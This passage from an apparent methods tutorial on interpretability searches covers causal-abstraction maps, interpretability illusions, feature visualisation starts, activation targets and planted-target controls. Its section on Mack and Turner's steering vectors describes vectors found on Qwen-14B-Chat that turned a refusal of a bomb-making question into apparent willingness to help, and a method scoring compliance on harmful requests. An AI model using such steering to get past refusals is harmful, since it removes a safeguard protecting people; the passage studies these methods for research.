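2. The map gives each vector new coordinates, chosen so that every single coordinate also identifies the input.
3. After a swap, the mixed coordinates reveal which base and source they came from, and hence which answer the algorithm requires.
4. The reverse map sends each mixture to some activation vector for which the network gives that answer.

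These steps do not depend on how the network solves the task. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that every answer is reachable from some activation vector in each layer. It also assumes that the network has enough units and layers to match the algorithm's order of steps.

The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, and gradient descent might never find it. In the experiments, however, gradient descent often found a map that worked as well. On the equality task, the flexible map reached over 80 per cent accuracy on untrained networks, and the drop in layer 3 of trained networks disappeared. On the name task, it reached perfect accuracy on untrained Pythia models of all four sizes tested. These models cannot do the task, so the theorem does not cover them. Presumably the map can still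 succeed because every test involves a swap, which lets the map change the activations.

The expressions "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" always have the same value but use different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to store the first expression's variables in its second layer, so the correct algorithm was known. In that layer, a linear search reached perfect accuracy for the correct algorithm and about 75 per cent for the other. With the flexible map, the difference almost vanished. They also trained a network on the second expression. There, the linear search reached about 65 per cent for the wrong algorithm, and the difference again almost vanished with the flexible map.

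Linear searches can also appear to succeed in networks that have not learned the task. Geiger and colleagues ran theirs on untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. The search could not raise interchange accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take the failure in small networks as reassurance that the method cannot create behaviour from random structure. But a search in a wide layer needs an untrained network as a control, because the method did raise accuracy in the large ones.

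A stricter test set can make success somewhat more informative. In the main experiments on the name task, the test sentences were new but could reuse names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained Pythia-410M. On the trained model, the flexible map still reached perfect accuracy, and the linear one did reasonably well. The earlier success on the untrained model therefore probably depended on memorising names.

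Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. They suggest using a linear map if there is reason to believe the variable is stored linearly, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity. Experimenters therefore have to choose before the search begins, and two teams could choose differently.

### The dormant pathway

Even a search for a single direction can find one that changes the output in the right way without carrying the variable in normal use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and illustrate it with a network of three hidden units. Its input is a number x, its hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is

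y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third unit passes x to the output. The first also holds x but is disconnected, since its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 3, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Copying h₁ alone gives (3, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, as does copying h₂ alone. But copying along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two, gives (2, 1, 1) and an output of 3. The disconnected unit h₁ differs between base and source, and the swap transfers part of this difference to the dormant unit h₂, which affects the output.

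Restarts would not correct this, because both directions have perfect scores. For a direction (a, b, c) of length 1, the output is correct for every pair of inputs if

(a + c)(2b + c) = 1

Both (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0)/√2 satisfy this equation, and a continuous path of other solutions connects them. The point a search reaches on that path depends on where it starts. If the search instead maximises the change in output, it finds neither of these directions but roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), which changes the output by about twice the required amount.

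More varied pairs could help if the disconnected unit h₁ equalled x on some texts but not on others. Copying along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output by the difference in h₁ between source and base, so pairs from texts where h₁ differs from x would give wrong outputs and expose the illusion.

### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the name task. An earlier analysis had found that attention heads, which move information between tokens, send a signal about the order of the names from layers 7 and 8 to later heads. It had found no significant role for the layer 8 MLP, which processes each token separately. This MLP computes 3,072 hidden activations and combines them into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation space don't affect anything that follows.

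They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total of layer outputs that later layers read. They then swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. Their main measure was the percentage by which a swap reduced the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. At 100 per cent, the model gives the two names equal odds on average, and above that it gives the wrong name higher odds. They also split each direction into a disconnected part and a remainder, and tested the remainder alone.

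| Part copied | Reduction in log-odds | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although copying the entire MLP had almost none. Few answers switched, but Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually share such a signal, so a shift of nearly half from one direction is substantial. Most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, which by definition cannot influence the output on its own. The three-unit network showed the same pattern. The direction in the residual stream kept about nine-tenths of its effect without its disconnected part.

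The illusion may also explain why researchers can make a language model state a different fact by editing layers that do not seem to store the original. These edits change a weight matrix along a single direction, and Makelov and colleagues show that copying along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit. A successful edit could therefore work by opening a dormant pathway, so it does not prove that the edited layer stored the fact.

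### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method that several of them had helped to develop. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, so the test could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credit the examples with advancing the field.

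The three-unit network shows why the definition is open to dispute. The activations along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and h₃ each contribute x to the output, and the activation along (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −x. One can say that h₃ carries the signal and the other two contributions cancel, or that (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries it and the other two cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles.

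They believe it is real in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components. They also expect similar directions in every MLP between two components that exchange a signal through the residual stream. If all these directions were genuine, each such MLP would have to contain representations of the signal that happen to cancel, which they consider implausible. This argument concerns how networks are likely to be organised, and interchange accuracy cannot settle it because both accounts predict the same outputs.

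Evidence from outside the search can help to assess its result. Makelov and colleagues derived another direction in the residual stream from the later attention heads, by calculating which change would most shift their attention from one name to the other. Although this calculation did not optimise the effect of a swap, copying along this direction reduced the log-odds by 111.5 per cent, and by 106.5 per cent without its disconnected part. The result supports their view that the residual stream carries the signal about name order, but the method required knowing in advance which heads use that signal.

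## Choosing where the search starts

Random restarts can require many runs when the best optimum has a small basin. If 1 per cent of random starts land in that basin, a 95 per cent chance of success takes 299 runs, compared with 14 if better-chosen starts land there 20 per cent of the time. Structured initialisation starts a search from a point built from data, a simpler solution or an earlier search, instead of from noise. This can greatly reduce computation, but the search may then return an answer because the start favoured it.

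### Where structured starts come from

Researchers can start a search from data, as Xiao and Kreiman did with photographs that already excited a unit. They can also start from the solution to a simpler problem. For example, Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalue method gives a direction from which contrast-consistent search could begin. Researchers can also start from the results of an earlier search. ADAPT starts its main search from prompts found by a beam search, and Akar continued a search from a suffix that another model had rewritten at the halfway point.

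These starting points have the limits of their sources. Starting from photographs biases the search towards answers that resemble the dataset, a simpler problem omits some of what made the original hard, and an earlier search may have missed the best basin.

A researcher can also start from what a rival hypothesis predicts. Someone who believes that a unit detects curves could start the search from stripes and see whether it moves to a curve. The favoured answer is harder to reach from there, so this starting point is more useful for testing the hypothesis than for speeding up the search.

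### One start for each kind of image

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, gave each kind of image that excites a unit its own start. They suspected that a single search mixes parts of different kinds, such as red and green peppers, because nothing specifies which kind to draw. For an output unit of CaffeNet, they proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the network on about 1,300 training images of the unit's class and recorded the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each.
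2. They compressed each activation vector to 50 numbers, then placed the images on a two-dimensional map where similar images lie close together.
3. They divided the map into ten clusters with k-means, a procedure that assigns each point to the nearest of ten centres and moves the centres until they settle.
4. They averaged the 15 images nearest to each centre, pixel by pixel.
5. They ran gradient ascent from each of the ten averages, with smoothing and jitter.

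For the bell pepper unit, the searches produced a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For the grocery store unit, they produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and the front of a shop. Nguyen and colleagues contrast their method with the random starts of Erhan and colleagues, which usually led to the same image. Random starts may therefore agree only because they all fall in the basin of one local optimum, although the two studies used different networks.

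Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of clusters by hand, and each cluster gives one start, so the number of images does not measure how many patterns the unit responds to.

They also applied the method to hidden units, using the 1,000 validation images that excited each unit most. The results for a unit hardly differed in the first two layers but varied more from the third layer on. This matches the pattern Xiao and Kreiman found.

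Some units in the sixth and seventh layers behaved differently. One gave much the same picture, a turtle with goggles, even when the search started from an average of human faces or of cars. In another case, searches that started from a photocopier and from a truck both led to a yellow dog. These results come from the network, the smoothing and jitter, or both, since the starting image cannot explain them.

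### Starts between two photographs

To see how the starting image affects the result, Nguyen and colleagues took two photographs of the same class from different clusters and made eight blends, each with more of the second photograph than the one before. They then ran a search from each blend. For the ostrich unit, the results showed either large heads against a blue sky or birds on a grassy plain, resembling one photograph or the other rather than a mixture.

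The two-pattern unit max(u·x, 0.9 v·x) behaves the same way. If the searches start at (1 − w)u + wv, with w rising in equal steps from 1/9 to 8/9, the first four end at u and the last four at v, because the boundary between the basins is at w ≈ 0.53. If u and v belonged to a continuous range of equally good images, searches from the blends could have ended close to where they started. The jump suggests that the two kinds of ostrich picture are separate optima. However, Nguyen and colleagues compared the images by eye, and without the final activations we cannot tell which optimum is higher.

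Starting a search inside one cluster did not always produce an image of that kind. In a row of blends for the fishing reel unit, the first two searches produced a close-up of a reel, and a distant fisherman first appeared in the third. Searches that started from a stuffed pepper and from a cut-open pepper both seemed to produce whole peppers.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or that whole peppers are so much more common that their basin is larger. One could test the first explanation by editing stuffing into photographs of whole peppers and checking whether the unit's activation changes. Until someone does, the absence of stuffed peppers from the results is weak evidence that the unit does not respond to them.

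### Choosing among starts by cycle consistency

A structured start can still depend on a random seed. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, encountered this problem with brain scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs. For each person, they trained an encoder that turns a scan into a vector of 128 numbers. They then searched for a rotation that would map one person's vectors into another's space, so that their responses to the same photograph would be close together. The search used photographs that only one of the two people had seen, so it had no matching pairs.

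For each pair of people, the search has four steps:

1. Cluster each person's vectors with k-means.
2. Pair the clusters of the two people so that the similarities among one person's clusters resemble those among the other's.
3. Use the paired clusters to guess which vectors correspond, and calculate the rotation that fits these guesses best.
4. Rotate the vectors, match them to their nearest neighbours in the other space, calculate a new rotation and repeat.

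K-means begins from random centres, so different seeds gave different first rotations, and the later steps converged to different solutions, some of them poor. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues therefore ran ten seeds for each of the 56 ordered pairs of people and chose one rotation for each pair.

They based the choice on cycle consistency. If R_st carries person s's space to person t's, then going from s to t and on to a third person p should give the same result as going directly from s to p. They selected the set of rotations that maximises

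J = average over all s, t, p of (1/d) tr((R_st R_tp)ᵀ R_sp)

where d is 128 and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The agreement for one trio is 1 if the two routes are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

In two dimensions, the agreement is the cosine of the angle between the two routes. If the rotation from s to t is 30 degrees and the rotation from t to p is 40, the route through t totals 70 degrees. A direct rotation of 70 degrees from s to p therefore scores 1, while a faulty candidate of 160 degrees scores 0.

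With ten candidates for each of 56 pairs, there are 10⁵⁶ possible selections, too many to try. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues began with a random selection and went through the pairs one at a time, each time switching to the candidate that gave the highest J. They stopped when no switch raised J, repeated the process from 100 random selections and kept the best.

The selection used only the rotations. The researchers kept 515 photographs that all eight people had seen for the final test. For each photograph, they took one person's response and ranked another person's 515 responses by their similarity to it. The response to the same photograph had an average rank of 2.70, compared with 258 for guessing, and came first 78 per cent of the time. This unlabelled method came fairly close to using rotations calculated from matching pairs, which gave an average rank of 1.68 and put the correct response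 first 88 per cent of the time.

The selection is also a search with local optima. When Marcos-Manchón and colleagues repeated it 100 times, 63 runs gave the same selection. The other runs made little difference to the average rank, which always lay between 2.67 and 2.77. This test does not cover the k-means seeds, because every run chose from the same ten candidates per pair.

Unlike keeping the run with the lowest loss, cycle consistency uses information from other pairs of people, so it can reject a rotation that looks good on its own but conflicts with the rest. But it cannot detect errors that agree with each other. In the two-dimensional example, suppose every rotation into person p's space is 90 degrees too large. The rotation from t to p becomes 130 degrees and the one from s to p becomes 160. The two routes still agree, since 30 + 130 = 160, and the score is still 1. Independent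 errors are unlikely to line up like this in 128 dimensions, but a near-symmetry in one person's data could cause the same error in every search. The 515 shared photographs were therefore needed to show that the selected rotations were correct as well as consistent.

### Mack and Turner's search for steering vectors

Local optima can also be useful. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for steering vectors without deciding in advance what behaviour they should cause. They added a vector θ of fixed length R to an early layer and searched for the vector that changed a later layer's activations most. In one of their standard versions, the search maximises

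Σ ‖a(θ) − a(0)‖²

where a(θ) is the later layer's activation vector at one token with steering, a(0) is the vector without it, and the sum runs over tokens and prompts.

The searches start from random vectors, and different starts can end at different optima. Mack and Turner hoped that each optimum would correspond to a different behaviour. They also required every new vector to be perpendicular to all earlier ones, which stops a search from returning to an optimum already found.

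Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with a single prompt that asked how to make a bomb. Most of the vectors only reworded the model's refusal. Two made it answer as though the question concerned a fantasy game, and two made it seem willing to give real advice, although one of these also drifted into fantasy as the conversation continued. Random vectors of the same length usually reworded the refusal or changed nothing. This comparison is Mack and Turner's subjective impression, but it suggests that length alone does not explain why four of the trained vectors did more.

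Requiring the vectors to be perpendicular makes later results depend on earlier ones. Suppose two behaviours correspond to the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Once the search has found the first, it can look only along (0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the second.

*Deep Causal Transcoding*, a later version of the method, replaces the random start with the solution of a simpler problem. When the vector θ is short, the average change in the later layer's activations is approximately Jθ, where J is a matrix of slopes. The search starts from the directions for which Jθ is longest, which can be found with standard linear algebra. To save time, the method uses the slopes of 32 random combinations of the later activations instead of the slopes of every activation.

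The main search then improves many steering vectors v at once, each paired with an output direction u. It repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the steering vectors so that they are all perpendicular.
2. Calculate the gradients of u·Δ(Rv) with respect to u and v.
3. Replace u and v with these gradients, rescaled to length 1.

Because the gradient step comes after the adjustment, the final vectors may not be perpendicular. With 512 vectors, the search typically converges in about ten rounds.

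*Deep Causal Transcoding* compares the simple solution with the full search on harmful requests, measuring willingness to comply by the difference between the model's scores for "Sure" and "Sorry". The best vector from the simple solution was not much worse than the best from the full search. But the simple solution can supply at most 32 useful directions, whereas 240 of the 512 vectors from one full search exceeded a chosen threshold. These 240 overlap considerably, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.36. The simple solution may therefore be enough for finding one effective vector, but not for learning how many kinds there are.

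Simple solutions do not always work well. The discussion of the first version mentions an attempt, on a smaller model, to use the directions in which the objective curves most steeply around θ = 0. These are closely related to the directions for which Jθ is longest, but they appeared to do nothing interesting at any length.

A search can also build on the result of an earlier one. In *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) took a vector found by Mack's method and looked for perpendicular vectors with a similar effect. They found more than 800 that made a model write code. A search that started close to the original vector and returned to it would not have revealed the others.

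### How a start can return what the researcher expects

Researchers often know what they hope to find. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* points out that many searches are confirmatory, since researchers find a direction for honesty or politeness only because they look for one. Building the starting point from the expected answer makes this problem worse.

In the case of the two-pattern unit, a researcher who expects a curve detector might start the search from 0.6u + 0.8v, which is mostly curve. As the search climbs to v, the score rises by a quarter and the image becomes a clean curve. This seems to confirm the researcher's expectation, even though the search has missed the stripes.

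*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* contains a possible case of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the realistic colours and coherent scenes in their images that the network has learned the overall structure and context of objects. But the averaged photographs they started from already contained a blurred version of both. For the milk can unit, a search designed to draw one central object produced a can without a relevant setting. When the same kind of search started from an average with a blurry brown surface, it produced a can on a table. The brown blur came from the starting image, though the network may well have helped to turn it into a table.

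The network classified some of Nguyen and colleagues' grocery store images most confidently as custard apples or figs, with grocery store second. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the method reveals the different kinds of image in the class, which includes photographs of fruit. It also means that the search stayed near a picture of fruit instead of moving to an image that the network would classify most confidently as a grocery store.

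### Controls for bias from the start

Anyone can check the activation that an input produces, no matter where the search for that input started. Claims about what the network has learned, which result is best, or whether the starting point improved the search need more support.

| Control | Claim it protects | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Same start on an untrained network | The result reflects something the network learned | The untrained network gives a similar result |
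| Start from a rival hypothesis | The result is the best or only answer | The search ends at another answer with an equal or higher score |
| Random starts with equal compute | The structured start improves the search | The best random run scores at least as high |

A researcher could test the milk can by running the same search from the same averaged image on a copy of CaffeNet with random weights. If a can on a table appeared there too, it would come from the starting image and the smoothing rather than from what the network had learned. Similarly, a reader of Mack and Turner's first post commented that gradient descent on a prompt's embeddings can make even a randomly initialised network output a chosen fact, so success with a trained network does not show that it knows the fact. The comment gives no data, but it fits with Sutter and colleagues' finding that a flexible map can succeed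 on untrained language models.

An untrained network is an imperfect comparison because its gradients may be much smaller, and the image would then resemble the starting point only because the search had barely moved. Researchers should tune the step size separately for each network and check that the activation rises substantially in both. Otherwise, they could attribute a result to the starting point when the trained network helped produce it.

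This control would not help the researcher who expects a curve detector, because the two-pattern unit does respond to curves and an untrained unit probably would not. Starting from a rival pattern, such as stripes, would help. That search ends at u with a score of 1.0, which disproves the claim that v is the best input. If it had moved from stripes to curves instead, the curve could not have come from the starting point. Nguyen and colleagues came close to such a test when one of the ostrich unit's clusters consisted mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, and the search from that cluster's average still produced ostriches.

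A search started from a rival answer can also stay there, with a lower score on the objective than the favoured answer. The unit may still respond to both, so the researcher should report both.

Comparing scores does not help when many answers score perfectly, as in the two-pixel example of activation matching. But a researcher who tried one start brighter on the left and another brighter on the right would learn that the activation does not determine which side is brighter. Someone who started only from the expected image would probably miss this.

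To test whether a structured start was worth building, researchers should compare it with random starts that use the same total compute, including the compute spent building the structured start. Suppose a structured search succeeds 70 per cent of the time and a single random run 15 per cent, but building the start takes as much compute as nine random runs. With the same total compute, a researcher could make ten random runs and have about an 80 per cent chance of at least one success.

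The start in *Deep Causal Transcoding* takes relatively little compute. It requires 32 backward passes, each of which calculates one gradient through the model, and one further pass of another kind for each vector. Ten rounds of the main search with 512 vectors require 5,120 backward passes. A fair comparison would therefore run the main search from 512 random directions, with one or two extra rounds to use the compute saved by starting randomly. If the resulting vectors were equally effective and varied, their quality would be due to the main search rather than the choice of start.

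## Choosing what the search is asked to reach

A good starting point cannot help if no input reaches the target, and a search that succeeds on one set of targets may fail on another. An experimenter has to decide which units or directions to search on, which activation level to aim for, which activation vector to match, and how many targets to pursue at once. Each decision can introduce its own bias. (In subspace search by intervention, the choice of base and source pairs plays the same role.)

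| Choice | Bias it can introduce |
|---|---|
| Units or directions | Easy targets make the search look more reliable than it is |
| Activation level | Aiming only for the maximum hides what a unit responds to moderately |
| Activation vector | A vector that no input produces makes a good search look like a failed one |
| Number of targets at once | Targets that conflict also look like a failed search |

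### Which units or directions

Suppose half of the latents in a layer respond to single words and half to topics, and a search succeeds on 90 per cent of the word latents and 40 per cent of the topic latents. Its success rate for the whole layer is 65 per cent. An experimenter who picks latents because they have short, clear descriptions might end up with four word latents for every topic latent, and would then report 80 per cent.

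Stratified sampling reduces this risk. The experimenter sorts the latents into groups and draws a fixed number from each. *ContextBench* proposed three properties for the sorting, which its developers expected to affect difficulty, and Cardoso and colleagues turned them into formulas for the ADAPT experiments:

- Density is the share of all tokens on which the latent is active.
- Locality is the average, over the latent's strongest dataset examples, of max(aᵢ) / Σaᵢ, where aᵢ is the activation on token i of the example.
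- Diversity is the number of different tokens with the highest activation in those examples, ignoring capital letters, divided by the number of examples.

An example with activations of 0, 8, 0 and 0 has a locality of 1, while one with activations of 2, 2, 2 and 2 has a locality of 0.25. If the strongest tokens in four examples are "Dog", "dog", "cat" and "dog", the diversity is 0.5.

Cardoso and colleagues scored the first 1,000 of about 16,000 latents in each of six layers. Using only the first 1,000 is probably harmless, since the order of latents in a sparse autoencoder is normally arbitrary. They split each of three properties into three ranges, which gives a grid of 27 cells. They describe four latents per cell, but their total of 81 per layer corresponds to three.

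Drawing equally from every cell gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones. If a search succeeds on 80 per cent of a cell with 90 latents and 20 per cent of a cell with 10, equal samples give an estimate of 50 per cent, but the rate for all 100 latents is 74 per cent. An estimate for the whole layer therefore has to weight each cell by its size. The sample also has too few latents per cell for firm claims about single cells. With 18 per cell across the six layers, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

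Stratifying does not prevent bias within a cell. *ContextBench* covers the same 27 combinations with 205 latents, but it looked for "interesting" latents in each. A latent may be more likely to seem interesting if its dataset examples share an obvious pattern, and such patterns may be easier for a search to find.

The 50 harder latents in the ADAPT experiments have the opposite bias. Cardoso and colleagues defined a latent's hardness as its maximum activation on the dataset divided by the average activation that greedy coordinate search reached on it. A latent on which the search averaged a quarter of the maximum therefore has a hardness of 4. They ranked the latents by hardness, divided them into fifths, and drew 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15 latents from the fifths, going from easiest to hardest.

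This sample suits a study of why greedy coordinate search fails, but it biases comparisons against that method, because the method was merely unlucky on some of the latents. Most of the latents rated for readability came from this sample, so ADAPT's lead in those ratings may be larger than it would be on an even sample.

Random directions also differ in difficulty. Thompson and colleagues drew 50 random directions at each of seven layers and found some much easier to align with than others. They therefore converted each result a into a standard score,

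z = (a − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the alignment for 1,024 random prompts. This prevents a few easy directions from dominating the average. It does not measure the optimality gap, because the best possible z can still differ between directions.

### Which activation level

Most feature visualisation aims for the highest activation. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) instead visualised a range of activation levels. They ran a million photographs through the image classifier InceptionV1 and recorded one activation vector per photograph, at a random position in the image. Always recording at the centre would have favoured whatever photographers tend to put there. They then looked for directions along which the vectors varied and searched for images at 32 levels along each.

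Dey and colleagues compared two ways of spacing these levels. Even spacing divides the range between the lowest and highest observed values into equal steps. Frequency spacing puts the same share of the observed activations between each pair of neighbouring levels. Most activations were at or near zero, so frequency spacing crowded the levels there. They found the images from even spacing more informative, judging by eye because they had no measure of how interpretable an image was.

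Suppose activations range from 0 to 10 and 90 per cent of them are below 1. Even spacing puts 4 of the 32 levels below 1, while frequency spacing puts 28 there and leaves only 4 for the rest of the range.

The better spacing depends on the question. Even spacing shows how the preferred image changes across the range, but it gives rare, strong activations far more targets than their frequency warrants. The two most extreme photographs also set the width of the steps, so a single photograph that raised the maximum from 10 to 40 would make them four times as wide. Frequency spacing shows more clearly what the direction does on ordinary photographs.

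The objective must also distinguish between the levels. Dey and colleagues maximised the cosine similarity between the target vector and the image's activations, which ignores the vectors' lengths. For most of their methods, the target at level s is m + sd, where m is the average activation vector and d is the direction, so targets at different levels point in different directions. Non-negative matrix factorisation has no average to add, so if the other components are zero, its targets are all multiples of d and the objective is the same at every level.

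In a test on artificial stripe detectors, this method produced images that did not vary meaningfully along a direction. Dey and colleagues suggest that requiring non-negative values caused this, but the objective alone may explain the result. For a single unit, an experimenter can avoid the problem by minimising (f(x) − ℓ)², where ℓ is the desired level.

The target activation level can change how a unit is described. The neuron that Thompson and colleagues searched 60 times would look like a detector of phrases such as "for example" in a search for the maximum, while searches at a level of 4 would return a mixture of texts. But a high target does not always isolate one pattern. A neuron in layer 3 responded to words such as "subsystem", to list numbers and to "depending" even at its highest activations.

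### Which activation vector

Activation matching needs a whole vector as its target, and a made-up vector may not be the activation of any input. Suppose a network maps a number x to the activations (x, 2x). The reachable vectors form a line, and the target (1, 1) is not on it. The squared distance to the target is smallest at x = 0.6, where it is 0.2. A search that stops there has found the global optimum, but an experimenter who expects a distance of zero would conclude that it had failed.

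Random vectors are especially likely to be unreachable. A rectifier never outputs a negative number, so a layer of rectifiers cannot produce a vector with a negative entry. If each entry is independently as likely to be negative as positive, a random vector for 20 units has about one chance in a million of having no negative entries. In a language model, almost all of activation space is unreachable because the number of prompts is finite, as the section on activation matching explains.

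A network may also respond differently to random vectors than to real activations. In the interim research report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan compared GPT-2 Small's activations on short texts with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance (how their entries vary together). He rotated each vector towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. The predictions began to change immediately for random vectors, but barely changed for real activations until the rotation reached about 40 degrees.

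*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports similar stable regions in trained models but not in randomly initialised ones, which suggests that training creates them.

These plateaus affect how close a match has to be. A small remaining error may have little effect on the output if the target is a real activation, but the same error could matter around a random one. Even for real activations, the evidence comes from random perturbations, and a search's remaining error may lie in a direction to which the model is more sensitive. Stefan also cautions that the result may have a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on unfamiliar activations. That would still be a reason not to draw conclusions about ordinary behaviour from random targets.

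Stefan found that GPT-2 was much less sensitive to random directions drawn uniformly than to random directions with a realistic covariance. A concept direction could therefore have more effect than a uniformly drawn one because of its covariance alone.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) use a stricter control. They build concept directions by averaging the activation differences between pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For the control, they average 30 activation differences between randomly paired texts, which gives a realistic covariance but no shared concept.

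An experimenter can also build a target from sparse-autoencoder latents, as *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) does to compare such vectors with real activations. These targets are a compromise between real and random ones, but they need checking. The same paper cites an earlier finding that replacing an activation with its sparse-autoencoder reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector equally far from the original.

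### How many targets at once

Adding targets can make a search impossible. Cardoso and colleagues used ADAPT to find prompts that activate two latents at the same token. They combined the activations f₁ and f₂ into

(f₁^0.1 + f₂^0.1)^10

which strongly favours balance. Activations of 10 and 0 score 10, while activations of 4 and 4 score 4,096. (A simple sum would prefer the unbalanced pair.) Some pairs of latents still could not be active together. If each latent fires on one particular word, for example, a single token cannot satisfy both. A failed search for such a pair is not evidence that either latent is hard to activate alone.

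The method worked better when one latent responded to a word and the other to a wider context. For a latent about Marvel films and one about magnets, it found a prompt containing "Stark magnet". This prompt shows that the two latents can be active together, but it would describe either one poorly.

More targets can also make a search easier. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for almost all settings of a language model's weights, different prompts produce different activations at the last token. The researchers found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. The last activation therefore identifies the whole prompt in principle, but their inversion method, SipIt, needs the activations at every position. They leave an efficient search from the last activation alone to future work.

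In an image model, the number of positions given a target can change what the optimised image shows. Dey and colleagues optimised for the target vector at every position in the image because optimising for it at one position gave less interpretable pictures. Repeating the target favours a pattern that fills the image, so the result may not show what input is needed to produce the vector at a single position.

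### The planted-target control

When a search fails to match a vector, an experimenter needs to know whether the search could have found a match if one existed. A planted target provides a test:

1. Choose a known input and record its activation vector.
2. Hide the input from the search, including from the choice of starting point.
3. Search for an input that reproduces the vector, with the same settings and compute as in the real experiment.
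4. Repeat this for many inputs and count how often the search recovers a match.

The experimenter should decide what counts as a match before starting the search. For language models, Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that normally only the original prompt matches exactly. For image models, an image that looks very different from the original may match its activations perfectly, so the experimenter should compare the activations rather than the pictures.

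The recovery rate r measures how reliably the search finds solutions that exist, a figure that the earlier examples of failed searches had to assume. If the probability that a solution exists was π before a failed search, it is afterwards

π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + 1 − π)

The following table is an illustration that starts from a probability of 50 per cent.

| Planted targets recovered | Probability of a solution after a failed search |
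|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 5% | 49% |

The value in the last row is close to the rate at which evolutionary prompt optimisation recovered one-word passwords in *ContextBench*. A failed search of that kind is almost no evidence about whether a model has a hidden password.

The recovery rate is an estimate. If a search recovers 18 of 20 planted targets, the measured rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. If the true rate were 68 per cent, a failed search would lower the probability to only 24 per cent. Experimenters should also tune the search on one set of planted targets and measure its recovery rate on another, since using the same set for both would inflate the rate.

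### What planted targets have shown

Słowikowski and Majewski tested whether a search could recover ten-token web texts from their last-layer activations in GPT-2 Small. The search adjusts a continuous embedding for each position and then tests the nearest real tokens. It recovered about 14 per cent of the texts exactly with 250 steps and about 84 per cent with 2,000. An experimenter who measured recovery with long runs but used short ones on the real target would therefore greatly overestimate how strongly a failed search suggests that no text produces that target.

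In another comparison, recovery rose from 66.9 to 97.5 per cent. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to testing up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000, but they also raised the number of steps from 1,000 to 2,000. With the smaller number of tokens, 2,000 steps were enough for 84 per cent recovery, so both changes probably contributed.

Recovery also depended on the choice of texts. With a fast version of the search, it was 35 per cent on web texts and 10 per cent on Wikipedia sentences. The search most often got common tokens wrong, such as "the", "and" and the comma. Error counts alone do not prove that these tokens are harder to recover, because they also appear more often. But Słowikowski and Majewski point out that the embeddings of common tokens lie close together, which makes them easy to confuse. A planted set of names and technical terms could therefore overestimate the recovery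 rate for ordinary sentences.

Planted targets can also show that a search is at fault. SipIt recovered all 100 texts in one set, while the two main versions of Słowikowski and Majewski's search recovered 73 and 96 per cent of the same texts. The solutions existed, so the misses were failures of the search. The SipIt experiment of Mishra and colleagues includes a similar control, since the method recovered prompts from ordinary activations before it failed on steered ones.

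### Whether planted targets are too easy

The main objection to the control is that planted targets may be easier to find than the unknown solution. They usually come from ordinary inputs, while the unknown solution might be a strange string of tokens or an unusual image. If there is a 50 per cent chance beforehand that a solution exists, and the search recovers 90 per cent of planted targets but would find the unknown solution only 30 per cent of the time, then the probability that a solution exists after a failed search is 41 per cent, not the 9 per cent calculated from the planted targets.

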